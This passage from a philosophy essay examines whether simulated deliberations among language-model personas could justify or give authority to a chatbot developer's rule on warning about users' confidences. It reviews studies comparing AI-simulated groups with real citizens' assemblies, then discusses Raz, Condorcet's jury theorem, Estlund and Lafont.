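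With a split like 450, 310 and 240, the developer can answer the complaint that it has imposed a rule no real discussion would have produced. But it could give the same answer if it had imposed either of the other two rules. To justify choosing B from the range, it needs a further principle, such as always adopting the most likely outcome, and the developer itself has chosen that principle. Enoch remarks that nobody should get a medal because she would have won under other conditions. A 45% chance that she would have won is an even weaker reason to give her one.

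The developer might instead choose the rule by lottery, giving B a 45% chance, A 31% and C 24%. Each rule would then have the same chance as in a real discussion, which is about as faithful to the group as a simulation could be. But Mina never agreed to a lottery. Luck would also have affected a real discussion, though her own remarks would have helped decide the result if she had taken part.

A range is probably most useful for deciding when to ask people. If nearly every run ends the same way, a real discussion may add little information. If the runs split, the outcome depends on what people happen to say to one another, so the developer has a good reason to hold a real discussion.

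Even this limited use requires the runs to vary as real discussions would. Fulay and colleagues set their models' *temperature*, which controls how random the output is, to zero so that other researchers could reproduce the results. At that setting, a simulated discussion would come out much the same every time, and the developer might mistake this sameness for agreement among its users. A higher temperature would produce more variety, but that variety would come from how the software picks words. It need not resemble the variety among people who interrupt each other, lose their tempers or remember a friend. The developer could find out whether it does only by comparing its runs with real discussions.

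## How closely AI models reproduce what groups of people decide

Several researchers have compared simulated discussions with real ones. Most of the simulations did badly, though not all in the same way. Models that answer survey questions for one person at a time have done much better.

### Opinions before anyone speaks

A simulated discussion has to start from roughly the right opinions. A team mostly from KAIST, a South Korean university, tested this in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* with 640 invented Koreans, each with a demographic profile and a short life story. A language model answered eight policy questions for each of them by choosing between two positions. The questions came from two national surveys of about 3,000 people each.

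With GPT-6-sol, the model the team used most, the share of modeled participants who chose a given position differed from the share of real Koreans who chose it by an average of 31 percentage points. For instance, 56% of real respondents preferred tax benefits to cash to encourage marriage and childbirth, but only 11% of the modeled ones did. Across all six models, the average gap ranged from 23 to 31 points.

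The life stories did not help. The gap was 30 points when the instructions included only sex, age, education and region, and 41 points when they included no profile.

The study also tested whether the models reproduced differences between groups. If older Koreans support a policy more than younger ones, modeled older people should also support it more than modeled younger people. GPT-6-sol got the direction right in 49 of 110 such comparisons and wrong in 51, with ten ties, which is about what guessing would achieve.

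The modeled participants were also too alike. Two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region made the same first and second choices from eight or nine options 4% to 8% of the time, compared with nearly half the time for two modeled participants.

An error of 31 points would matter a great deal for the warning rule. If 82% of the modeled participants accept it, real support could easily be 51%.

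### Debates and sealed monologues

The KAIST team then put modeled participants into groups of six, three on each side of a question, and had them debate for three rounds. After each round it polled every participant privately. Between 35% and 50% changed sides by the end. The transcripts looked like real deliberation, since participants answered one another's points and gave more reasons as the debate continued.

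To test whether the debate had caused these changes, the team ran the same groups again as *sealed monologues*, in which each participant still spoke three times but saw only its own earlier statements. In five of the six models, the outcomes of the debates and monologues differed by an average of less than half a participant out of six. For example, an average of 5.7 participants put the environment ahead of economic growth after both the debates and the monologues.

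The modeled participants did have some influence on one another, most clearly on whether to protect the environment through penalties or voluntary efforts, the one question that divided them fairly evenly. But Habermas wanted people to talk so that they could convince one another, and most of these groups would have reached the same result if nobody had heard anybody else.

A small change to the instructions made much more difference. When the team added one line to a participant's first turn, restating which side it was on, the share of GPT-6-sol participants who changed sides fell from 48% to zero. Participants run on the other models also changed sides much less. A developer could therefore get a deadlocked assembly or an open-minded one by adding or deleting a line that few readers of the announcement would see.

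A well-argued transcript may not show that anyone listened. Two other language models scored the transcripts for justification, respect and concern for the common good, and the monologues scored at least as well as the debates. These scores are rough, because two human raters who checked a sample often disagreed with each other and with the models.

### The Shin-Kori panel

The same team also simulated the 2017 Shin-Kori poll, which asked whether to resume or halt construction of the two reactors. For each AI model, it built 498 modeled participants from real respondents' records, chosen to match the panel in initial opinion, sex and age. The modeled participants answered the question, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and debated in 83 groups of six. The table shows what percentage of those who chose a side favoured resuming construction.

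| | Before information | After information | After debate | After sealed monologue | After debate, with a fictional plant name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 37.3 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 18.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 30.9 |
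| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 20.3 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 43.2 |

Of the six models, only Claude-Haiku-5.5 started close to the real panel. Information slightly raised support for resuming construction among real people but lowered it in five of the models. After the debate, all six models had a majority for halting construction, but the real panel recommended resuming it.

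The real figures leave out undecided people, which makes the panel look steadier than it was. The undecided share fell from 35.8% of the panel to 3.3%. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to about 57%, and support for halting rose from about 28% to about 39%. Many people made up their minds, but the balance between the two sides hardly changed. When the team offered the models an "undecided" option, 11% to 67% of simulated participants chose it at first, depending on the model, and 0% to 27% chose it after the debate.

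Information about the case in the models' training data does not explain their errors. All six could correctly state the panel's recommendation when the team asked directly, but that information should have moved their answers towards resuming. When the team repeated the simulation with a fictional name, Garam 1 and 2, and disguised most of the local place names, no model came more than two points closer to the real result, and three moved further away. For some models, the famous name may even have made the errors smaller.

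Another test gave each simulated participant an argument against its own position and varied only the supposed source. With GPT-6-sol, 93% switched sides when the instructions presented the argument as the participant's own last statement, 75% when they named no source, 34% when they credited an expert, and 18% when they credited another member of the group. Few real people would abandon their view of nuclear power because someone told them they had just argued for the opposite, though they may also discount what their neighbours say.

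When two groups of real respondents, such as supporters of two parties, differed by more than five points at the start, the models usually identified which group was more in favour. They got between 17 and 21 of 21 such comparisons right.

The test also put the models at a disadvantage. The real panel met for three days, questioned experts and had moderators, while each modeled participant had a profile of only five facts about the person and read two summaries of about 340 Korean characters. The team had also switched off the models' *reasoning*, the step-by-step work some models do before answering. A fuller simulation might have done better, but many proposals for simulating the public would use profiles with about as little detail.

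### What balanced information does

*America in One Room* was a 2019 event at which 526 registered voters discussed national policy. Afterwards, their hostility to the opposing party had fallen by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. *Before You Poll with LLMs* gave modeled versions of these voters balanced briefings and looked for the same change.

The participants simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B moved in the right direction, but five to seven times too far. GPT-5.1's participants became 0.50 points more hostile, and DeepSeek V3's hardly changed.

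The researchers then replaced the briefings with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as pasta, gardening and chess. In both models tested, GPT-5.1 and Gemini, the simulated Democrats and Republicans became 0.75 points less hostile to each other. Because articles unrelated to politics can reduce hostility in the models, a change in the right direction is weak evidence that a model has simulated anybody's thinking.

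The real voters also talked in small groups and heard from experts, while the modeled voters in the main test only read, which weakens the comparison. It also covers only one event in one country, and all five models now have successors.

### A hundred groups and four cards

Political questions have no answer key, so it is hard to tell whether a group has agreed on something true. This is easier to check with the Wason selection task, which has a correct answer. Participants see four cards, for example A, K, 4 and 7, and must decide which to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but many people choose A and 4.

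*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) replayed the discussions of 100 human groups who had tried this puzzle. Each person had answered alone, discussed the puzzle by text chat, and answered again. Shao used a version of DeepSeek to model each person, starting from that person's first answer, and ran it in both its ordinary chat mode and a reasoning mode.

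Shao compared how often everyone in a group finished with the same answer. About a fifth of the real participants never posted a message, and depending on how one counts them, between 24% and 57% of the human groups reached full agreement. The modeled participants almost never stayed silent.

One fair comparison uses the 45 groups in which everybody spoke. Of these, 51.1% reached full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the matching simulations in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode, gaps of 34.1 and 44.4 percentage points. A second comparison, based on the answers people submitted in 98 groups, gave almost the same gaps of 34.0 and 43.9 percentage points.

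The model's groups also agreed on wrong answers, so skill at the puzzle probably doesn't fully explain their agreement. In reasoning mode, 84% of groups agreed on the right answer. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with the words *maple*, *birch*, *lantern* and *candle*, 98.7% of the groups still reached full agreement, but 74% agreed on a wrong answer. Only 13% of the human groups had agreed on a wrong answer to the original puzzle.

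Unlike in most of the Korean debates, the outcome of these discussions sometimes depended heavily on what the other participants wrote. In chat mode, 87% of groups reached full agreement when participants could see one another's messages, but only 31% did when they couldn't. In reasoning mode, the figures were 100% and 91%. So other participants can influence a model too much in one setting and very little in another.

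Shao also tried a question with no correct answer, using a classroom discussion among 20 people about the ethics of AI in hiring. This time the modeled participants agreed less than the real ones and held on to their opinions more stubbornly. Twenty people are too few for a firm conclusion, but if the error can go either way, a developer cannot correct it by subtracting 34 points from the modeled agreement.

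The main result comes from one logic puzzle and mostly from one model, though a smaller model from another company also agreed too often. Shao chose the 45-group comparison after seeing the data. The originally planned comparison of all 100 groups showed larger gaps, but the silent participants accounted for part of them.

If discussions of the warning rule went the same way, the 90 who voted against it would be the most likely to disappear from the simulation. The developer would then announce that everyone had come to support the rule, and Mina would look like the only objector.

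### Measuring whether a group reasons consistently

A discussion should not always produce full agreement, because people can understand one another perfectly and still want different things. The *Deliberative Reason Index*, a measure that political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies, allows for such disagreement. Members rate how far they agree with a list of considerations, which are statements about the topic, and then rank some policies. Two members who hold similar views on the considerations should rank the policies about as similarly.

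The index uses *rank correlation*, which is 1 when two people put everything in the same order and −1 when their orders are exactly opposite:

DRI = 1 − (2 ÷ n) × Σ |ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)|

Here ρ is the rank correlation, Cᵢ is member i's ratings of the considerations, and Pᵢ is member i's ranking of the policies. The sum is over all n pairs of members. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap between how similarly two members rate the considerations and how similarly they rank the policies.

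Suppose Mina, the man whose sister was attacked and the nurse fill in such a survey about the warning rule:

| Pair | Correlation on considerations | Correlation on policies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mina and the man | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The man and the nurse | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Mina and the nurse | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

The gaps add up to 0.9, so the index is 1 − (2 ÷ 3) × 0.9 = 0.4. Mina and the man lower it most, because they share most of their concerns but want quite different policies. Mina and the nurse disagree about almost everything, but they hardly lower it because their disagreement is consistent across concerns and policies. If Mina and the man talk until their correlation on policies rises to 0.5, their gap shrinks to 0.3 and the index rises to 0.6, although the three still do not agree on a rule.

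*The Deliberative Deficit*, by Maurice Flechtner, a researcher in Zurich, draws on 1,980 runs in which five AI participants answered such a survey twice. In two-thirds of the runs they discussed the topic in between, and in the rest they answered again without discussion. The topics came from 12 real citizens' assemblies, and the models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The real assemblies raised their index by about 0.099 on average. The AI groups gained about 0.029 compared with answering again without discussion, and only when the instructions spelled out how to deliberate well. That gain was too uncertain to pass a stricter statistical test. It was largest on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. On Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala, Sweden, discussion lowered the index. The AI groups scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of how respectful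 and well-argued the discussion was, and real people scored 2.98.

Flechtner also measured diversity, as the average distance between two members' sets of answers. In real assemblies, it fell from 18.8 to 17.6. In the AI groups, it started at about 6.5, roughly a third of the human figure, and rose to between 6.8 and 6.9.

The low starting figure is not very surprising, since the participants in these runs had no profiles and mostly came from the same model. A pilot of 60 discussions gave participants profiles based on the answers of real assembly members. Diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level, probably because each profile listed what set one cluster of people apart from the rest. Yet the index did not improve. Real people had moved closer together on considerations and even more so on policies, while the modeled participants moved closer only on considerations.

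The pilot covered only three topics and two models, so it is a reason for suspicion more than a firm result. The index also measures a pattern in people's answers that could appear even if they hadn't reasoned well. Still, a group that doesn't show the pattern gives little evidence of having deliberated as real people do.

### Predicting one person at a time

The most encouraging results concern individuals. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A language model then used each transcript to predict how that person would answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

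The 2024 version of the study became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later, not the percentage of answers the model got right. The team made this adjustment because people don't always repeat their answers.

A later version of the study used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reported the unadjusted figures:

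| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, with a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best model came within about four points of how well people predict themselves, which is a real achievement. Demographic facts were hardly more useful than the most common answer. This helps explain the Korean results, because most of the information the models had about the Korean participants was demographic.

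Other researchers call a model of one particular person a *digital twin*. Twin-2K-500, a large dataset for building digital twins, contains the answers of 2,058 Americans. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), their tasks included personality tests, puzzles and a pricing study. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that twins built from the dataset predicted people's answers correctly 71.7% of the time, or about 88% as often as people repeated their own answers. But the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that researchers looked for.

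Detailed personal data sometimes add almost nothing to a model's accuracy. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an accuracy score of 0.748 for digital twins given a person's full record, 0.746 for twins given only demographic facts, and 0.629 for random answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a model can have a low average error on personality questionnaires just by staying close to how people generally answer.

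### From one person to a group

Even if the developer's model did predict 73% of Mina's survey answers, it would not follow that 500 such models could predict what 500 people would decide together.

A model can predict most individuals correctly and still miss the disagreement under discussion. If 410 of 500 people would accept the warning rule, a model that predicts "accept" for everybody is right 82% of the time. That is better than the 72.8% that Park and colleagues achieved from interviews and surveys (though on different questions), but it misses all 90 people who object. Their simulations had a milder form of this problem. Even with both interviews and surveys, the spread of answers was 13% narrower than among the real participants, and people's separate attitudes correlated too strongly.

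A survey also asks a person what she thinks while nobody is arguing with her, but a model of a discussion has to predict how she reacts to what others say. Park and colleagues tested simple reactions by running five published experiments on both the real people and their simulations. The best-informed simulations predicted well which experiments had larger effects, but they typically overstated the effects by a factor of about five. Such errors can build up in a discussion. If a modeled participant reacts too strongly to the first speaker, everyone after that responds to a remark the real person would not have made.

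People also differ in whether they speak at all. Mina's survey answers don't show whether she would have interrupted the man, waited for him to finish or gone home early.

A better test would interview people for two hours, build models of them, and then compare the models with what the people decide when they deliberate on something that matters to them. Park's team conducted detailed interviews but had no deliberation to compare its models with, and the Shin-Kori simulation, which did have a real deliberation, used only five facts about each person.

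### What better models might fix

Some of these failures probably come from giving models too little information, and developers can supply more. The developer in Mina's case already has her old survey answers, which should work better than her age and address alone. Models may also be improving at telling groups apart. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, gave models the national result for a survey question and asked how particular groups differed from it. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 got the direction of the difference right about 79% to 83% of the time, and Imam's own specially trained model did so 84% of the time. But a new rule that no survey has asked about has no national result to give the models. Imam also runs the company that sells his model and has not disclosed how it was trained.

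Newer models are not always more accurate. In the Korean surveys, GPT-6-sol was off by 31 points and the much older GPT-4.1-mini by 30. Better reasoning could even make some errors worse, because a model imitating a confused person has to reproduce that confusion. In the card experiment, 11% of the reasoning mode's participants started with the right answer and 85% ended with it. Shao cautions that the two modes also differ in other ways, so this result does not show that more capable models agree more.

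Training a model on recordings of real people deliberating, as Leike planned, might help more. None of the discussion experiments above did this. Their models were only instructed to imitate real deliberation, and did not imitate it well.

For now, the KAIST team suggests using simulated debates to find arguments rather than to predict decisions. But the team had no record of the real arguments, so it could not tell which ones the models had missed, and Mina's objection might have been among them.

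A developer that still wants to predict a decision can follow the procedure in *Before You Poll with LLMs*. It would first have a small sample of real people deliberate on the subject, then simulate the same people and compare how the real and simulated opinions change. If the simulated opinions move in the wrong direction on questions about people's identities, such as what they think of the other party, the developer should not use the model. If they only move too far, the developer can scale the results down. The developer would therefore have to let some of its users discuss the warning rule before it could trust a simulation of the rest.

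## Whether reliable answers could give a modeled agreement authority

If a future model passes tests like these, the developer could stop claiming that its users have agreed to the warning rule and appeal to the model's record instead. If modeled discussions arrive at justified rules more often than real discussions do, people seem to have a reason to follow those rules whether or not they agreed to them. Similarly, many drivers follow a navigation app's route without having consented to it, because they get lost less often when they do.

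### Authority that needs no consent

The best theoretical support for this reply comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz (1939–2022). Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify a person in subjecting her will to someone else's. His answer, the *service conception*, is that a legitimate authority serves the people under it by helping them do what they already have reason to do. *The Service Conception* restates two of his conditions roughly as follows:

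- The *normal justification thesis*: a person would conform better to the reasons that apply to her if she let the authority's commands guide her than if she did not.
- The *independence condition*: on the matter in question, it is better for her to conform to those reasons than to decide for herself.

Neither condition mentions consent. A lifeguard might judge correctly whether the water is safe nine times out of ten, while a swimmer who wants to avoid dangerous currents does so only six times out of ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, the lifeguard is right in six out of seven disagreements. So the swimmer does better if she lets the red flag replace her own judgment than if she weighs it against her impression of the waves and sometimes goes in anyway. Raz calls this replacement *preemption*, and it distinguishes obeying an authority from taking advice.

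The independence condition limits the argument to matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker might choose husbands better than most women choose their own, but most people would rather make that choice themselves than improve their odds of a good match.

Even if the model is excellent, Raz's thesis doesn't give the developer everything it needs. The developer compares modeled discussions with real ones, whereas Raz's thesis compares following a command with what a particular person would do otherwise. A model could outperform most citizens' assemblies and still be worse than Mina at judging when to share something told in confidence, especially if she has worked on a crisis line for twenty years. The rule might then have authority over other users but not over her. As with normative consent, a duty not to obstruct warnings would not give the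 developer permission to issue them.

It is debatable whether the warning rule meets the independence condition. For a woman whose former partner has threatened her, a good rule plainly matters more than who chose it. But Mina may care more about having some say in who reads her messages than about a slightly better rule. The developer's case gets stronger as the improvement in the rule gets larger.

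Raz also holds that people are justified in following an authority only if they can form reliable beliefs about whether it is legitimate, as Placani explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Placani thinks this condition causes trouble for the whole theory. It is a problem for the developer, which has to give Mina some way to tell a reliable model from one that merely writes well.

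### Five hundred voters and one source

The developer might point to the number of modeled participants. The Marquis de Condorcet, who described voting cycles, also proved a theorem in 1785 that seems to make large groups almost infallible. His *jury theorem* assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each voter has the same chance p of being right, which is greater than one half. It also assumes that the voters are independent, so that learning that one of them is right tells you nothing about the others. The chance that a majority is right then rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. For n voters it is

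P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n ÷ 2

where k is the number of voters who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.216 and the chance that exactly two are right is 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 500 such voters, a correct majority fails to appear only about four times in a million.

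Now suppose the voters sometimes share a source. With probability 0.8, they all repeat one verdict, which is right with probability 0.6. Otherwise they judge independently as before. For 500 voters, the chance of a correct majority is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1, or about 68%.

| Number of voters | Majority right if all judge independently | Majority right if all repeat one verdict with chance 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
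| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 61.0% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| 101 | 98% | 68% |
| 500 | 99.9996% | 68% |

Five hundred voters who share this source are about as reliable as five independent voters. Adding more voters would not help, because the majority can be right at most 68% of the time.

Much weaker copying can do similar damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes models with an "opinion leader" whom each other voter copies with some probability. Suppose that each voter, separately, copies one common verdict a fifth of the time. If that verdict is wrong, each voter has a 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, chance of being right, and the majority of a large crowd will usually be wrong too. Overall, the majority is right about 74% of the time with 101 voters, 67% with 500 and 60% with 5,000. If p is 0.6, adding voters eventually makes the majority less reliable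 whenever the chance of copying is above one sixth.

When one language model writes all 500 parts, the participants share its training data and its designers' instructions. In experiments, modeled groups have often been much less varied than real ones. Nobody knows how often the participants in effect repeat a single verdict, so the 0.8 is only an illustration. Real voters also read the same newspapers and speak the same language. Dietrich and List write in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's independence assumption arguably fails in every courtroom, because all the jurors have watched the same witnesses.

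Among cases with the same shared evidence, the jurors' remaining errors may well be independent. But when that evidence includes a witness's convincing lie, each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, so the theorem still doesn't apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more believable theorem that allows for misleading evidence. As the group grows, its reliability approaches the chance that the shared evidence points the right way plus half the chance that it points neither way. If the evidence is good in 70% of cases, neutral in 10% and misleading in 20%, even a very large jury will be right only 75% of the time.

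Deliberation can help by letting people share evidence. A nurse, a police officer and a woman who has fled a violent partner each know something the other two don't, and after talking, each can judge using what all three know. Three modeled participants that draw on the same model's training have much less to share.

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, gives other reasons for not relying on the theorem. Political questions often have more than two answers, and when a vote offers only two, they may not be the best two available. There is also no guarantee that voters do better than a coin flip. People with a systematic prejudice can be wrong nearly every time on questions that involve it. If each of the 500 has a 40% chance of being right, then by the same formula the majority is almost certainly wrong.

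A model could still be reliable for other reasons, as a single good doctor can be, but the developer could not then attribute that reliability to the 500 participants.

### Checking the answers without an answer key

Condorcet's theorem also requires that the correct answer not depend on what the voters decide. Someone who reads Habermas as saying that agreement helps to make a norm valid cannot use the theorem, because there is no correct answer for a model to find before the discussion. On the epistemic reading, there may already be one. The standard of correctness could be an eternal moral truth, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a standard society has constructed for itself would also do, provided that it did so before the vote. For example, if the users had already decided that the rule should prevent as many serious injuries as possible, a proposal could be right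 or wrong by that standard.

Nobody has settled on a standard for the warning rule, so it is unclear how the developer could establish its model's record. A high score in mathematics or chess would not be enough. Flechtner argues in *The Deliberative Deficit* that confidence in groups of AI models comes mostly from tasks with checkable answers, and that there is no principled reason to expect the same ability on questions where people legitimately hold different values. He holds that a group of models cannot be said to deliberate if it falls short on any measure in his experiments, but that doing well on all of them would not prove that it can.

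Comparing modeled decisions with real ones has a different drawback. If the real decision is treated as the correct answer, any departure from it counts as an error by the model. Even a perfect score would then show only that the model is as good as real discussion, but the developer's reply works only if the model is better.

Even with an independent answer key, comparing modeled discussions with real ones could be very expensive. Suppose modeled discussions are right 70% of the time and real ones 65%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Showing that difference reliably by the usual statistical standards would take about 1,400 questions, each put to a real assembly. If a real assembly costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, as Leike estimated, the test would cost hundreds of millions.

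History might provide a test of reliability. A model could be trained only on texts written before 1700. It would be impressive if its modeled participants, after discussion, condemned slavery and accepted religious freedom, and more impressive if they did not also condemn things that people now rightly accept. But this test relies on opinions that are settled today, so it can't check answers to questions that are still unsettled, such as when a chatbot should break a confidence.

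Parts of the warning rule are easier to check. The developer could run a trial, have investigators follow up 200 warnings, and learn that 150 of them concerned a real danger. If a model had predicted this result, there would be some reason to trust its predictions about how often the software is right. But the trial would not show how many needless police visits are worth accepting to prevent one assault, which is much of what the users disagree about.

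Mina could read the modeled discussion and judge its arguments herself. If she finds them convincing, she no longer needs to defer to the model, but if she can't judge them, she still needs a record that nobody has.

### Being right and being in charge

Even if the developer solved these problems and could show that its model usually finds the right rule, Estlund denies that authority would follow. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" He uses the term *expert/boss fallacy* for the inference that someone who knows best is therefore entitled to rule. A doctor usually knows more about a patient's illness than the patient does, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

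Estlund's argument, however, concerns what people can accept and doesn't require consent. He asks readers to suppose that one religion is true and has implications for politics. If knowledge entailed authority, believers in that religion would be entitled to rule everyone else, including people who sincerely doubt that the believers know anything special. Those doubts, though mistaken, seem to block the step from knowledge to authority.

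Some doubts carry no such weight. Estlund does not think a justification fails because a Nazi rejects it, or because someone who simply wants power over others does. So he requires a justification to be acceptable to all *qualified* points of view, which excludes crazy or vicious ones. A view does not have to be true to be qualified. Even if the pope had a direct line to God, atheists' disbelief would still count, and nobody could justify coercing them by appealing to Catholic doctrine.

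In a 2006 exchange in the online magazine Cato Unbound, the economist Bryan Caplan argued against Estlund that if economists know more about economic policy, perhaps they should have more votes. Estlund answered that some citizens could reasonably doubt the benefits of the extra education, and that he didn't need to share those doubts. Mina's distrust of the model seems at least as reasonable. She only has to show that a sensible person could doubt that this kind of model would be right about the warning rule, not that it is wrong.

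Caplan objected that a majority bosses people just as much as a panel of economists would. Estlund agreed in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), and said that "What makes you boss?" was a real question that sometimes has a good answer. His answer for democracy, *epistemic proceduralism*, gives reliability an important role. He points out that if fairness were all that mattered, a coin toss would be as good as an election. On this view, democratically made laws have authority because the procedure tends to do better than chance and all qualified points of view can accept that it does, even if it isn't the most accurate procedure available.

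His model for this is a jury trial. If a jury acquits a man, his neighbours have a duty not to punish him themselves, even if he is guilty. The duty depends partly on trials being fairly good at finding the truth, but it doesn't lapse whenever a trial gets the wrong answer.

Suppose a company can simulate juries, and its simulations are right more often than real juries. A jailer runs one and gets an acquittal for a prisoner whom a real jury convicted. The simulation's reliability gives him a strong reason to tell the court, and the court may have a duty to reopen the case. But he still should not release the prisoner himself, because only the court has the authority to do that, however reliable the simulation is.

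A defender of modeled agreements can answer part of Estlund's objection, because whether doubt is reasonable depends on the evidence, and the evidence can change. Few people would take seriously someone who doubted astronomers' predictions of eclipses. If a model built up a similar public record over several decades, doubting it might no longer be a qualified point of view. The objection would then fail for the questions the record covered, but it would still apply to disputes about values, where nobody can build a comparable record.

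In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues more broadly that Estlund's objection does not block every argument for giving power to those who know best. But he also thinks that greater expertise need not bring greater authority, because which options are feasible may depend on who is choosing. The warning rule could be an example, since users might put up with trained human readers if they had designed the scheme themselves but leave if the developer imposed it. A model that chose the best option open to the developer might then do worse than ordinary users choosing imperfectly among better options.

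Some of Raz's critics doubt that reliability alone could ever explain authority. Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that the normal justification thesis does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, denies that the soundness of a democracy's decisions can fully explain its authority. If they are right, an accurate model would lack something that an election has, even among people who fully trusted the model. In his essay, Raz considers a related complaint, that his theory overlooks a special bond between a government and the people it governs, and discusses whether consent or membership of a community could create one. A company's users are hardly a political community, so the developer may not need such a bond, but it would then need some other account of its right to decide.

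### Deferring to a better-informed public

The developer might say that its modeled participants are ordinary citizens who have had time to think, so it isn't asking anyone to obey experts. It might add that Mina would agree with the participants if she had thought about the matter for as long as they had.

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, criticizes real citizens' assemblies on similar grounds. In her book *Democracy without Shortcuts*, she objects to proposals that give binding power to experts or to a few randomly chosen citizens because they demand *blind deference*, which means the rest of the public has to comply with decisions without having taken part in the reasoning behind them. *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?* explains her view that rule by experts skips justifying policies to the people who must comply, and that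 rule by lottery bypasses the wider public whose opinions deliberation was supposed to change.

When an assembly's discussion succeeds, its members' views can move away from the public's. Suppose the members begin with the same range of opinions as the public and change their minds after a week of good discussion. Everyone else missed that discussion and has to live under a rule that still looks wrong to them. A modeled assembly creates the same gap, but without 500 real people who could go home and explain to their neighbours what persuaded them.

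In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) also compares the idea that assembly members are "citizen-representatives" with the populist idea that a leader embodies the people. A leader who thinks he embodies the people may see no need to consult them. A developer that relies on its participants' likeness to real users makes a similar claim, since likeness is the only connection between Mina and the participant that speaks for her.

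A defender can fairly reply that Lafont asks for too much. In a country of millions, no law will ever have everyone's considered support, and nobody has time to study every question. People routinely trust safety inspectors and weather forecasters, and it would be strange to judge their trust in a well-tested model differently.

The reply is right about trust, but trusting a forecaster differs from being under her command. Someone who hears a forecast of rain can leave her umbrella at home and get wet. If the forecast is wrong too often, she can start using another one. Mina can do the same with a modeled discussion that is published as evidence. Once the developer treats its result as binding, she has to live with the rule however little she trusts the model. (Lafont herself distinguishes political, reflective and informational senses of blind deference.)

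### Representing arguments instead of people

The political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer suggested in 2008 that a forum might represent *discourses*, or shared ways of understanding an issue, instead of individual people. One person may be drawn to several discourses, and choosing participants by lottery can easily leave out an unusual one. Under this idea, called *discursive representation*, a good discussion can leave people out as long as every argument is present.

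The defender's best answer to complaints about who was missing is probably that a model can supply the missing perspectives. Veri's *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes* models the discursive profiles of people in real citizens' assemblies, partly to test whether language models can stand in for perspectives that small groups lack. If the developer's model presented the arguments of someone who fears assault, someone who distrusts software and someone who wants a place where nobody is assessing her, it might seem to make no difference that Mina stayed at home, because her argument was included.

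A developer that gives each discourse one voice can no longer rely on the number of participants who accepted the rule, because it doesn't matter whether 410 accepted it or four. Somebody still has to weigh the arguments against each other, because even a complete list of arguments doesn't determine how much weight each deserves.

It is also hard to know when the list is complete. Mina did not know that she wanted a place free from assessment until another user questioned her, so a search through old surveys might never have found that argument. The obvious way to find missing arguments is to publish the list and let people add to it. A model can make the first draft much longer, but the people who might notice a gap still have to see that draft.

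Even if the list were complete, people could still complain that they were left out. Election officials do not turn a voter away because thousands of others with the same opinions have already voted. She is owed a vote because the law will bind her, even if others have already made her argument. Discursive representation therefore does a good deal to show that a discussion missed nothing important, but much less to show that Mina has to accept the result.

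### What a reliable model could claim

Using a modeled discussion as advice requires the least evidence that the model is reliable. A developer can use a discussion that turns up objections the staff missed, whether or not the model is right about anything else. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner similarly distinguishes tools, which extend people's reasoning but leave them the final judgment, from agents whose contributions carry weight of their own. He thinks the evidence supports using language models only as tools.

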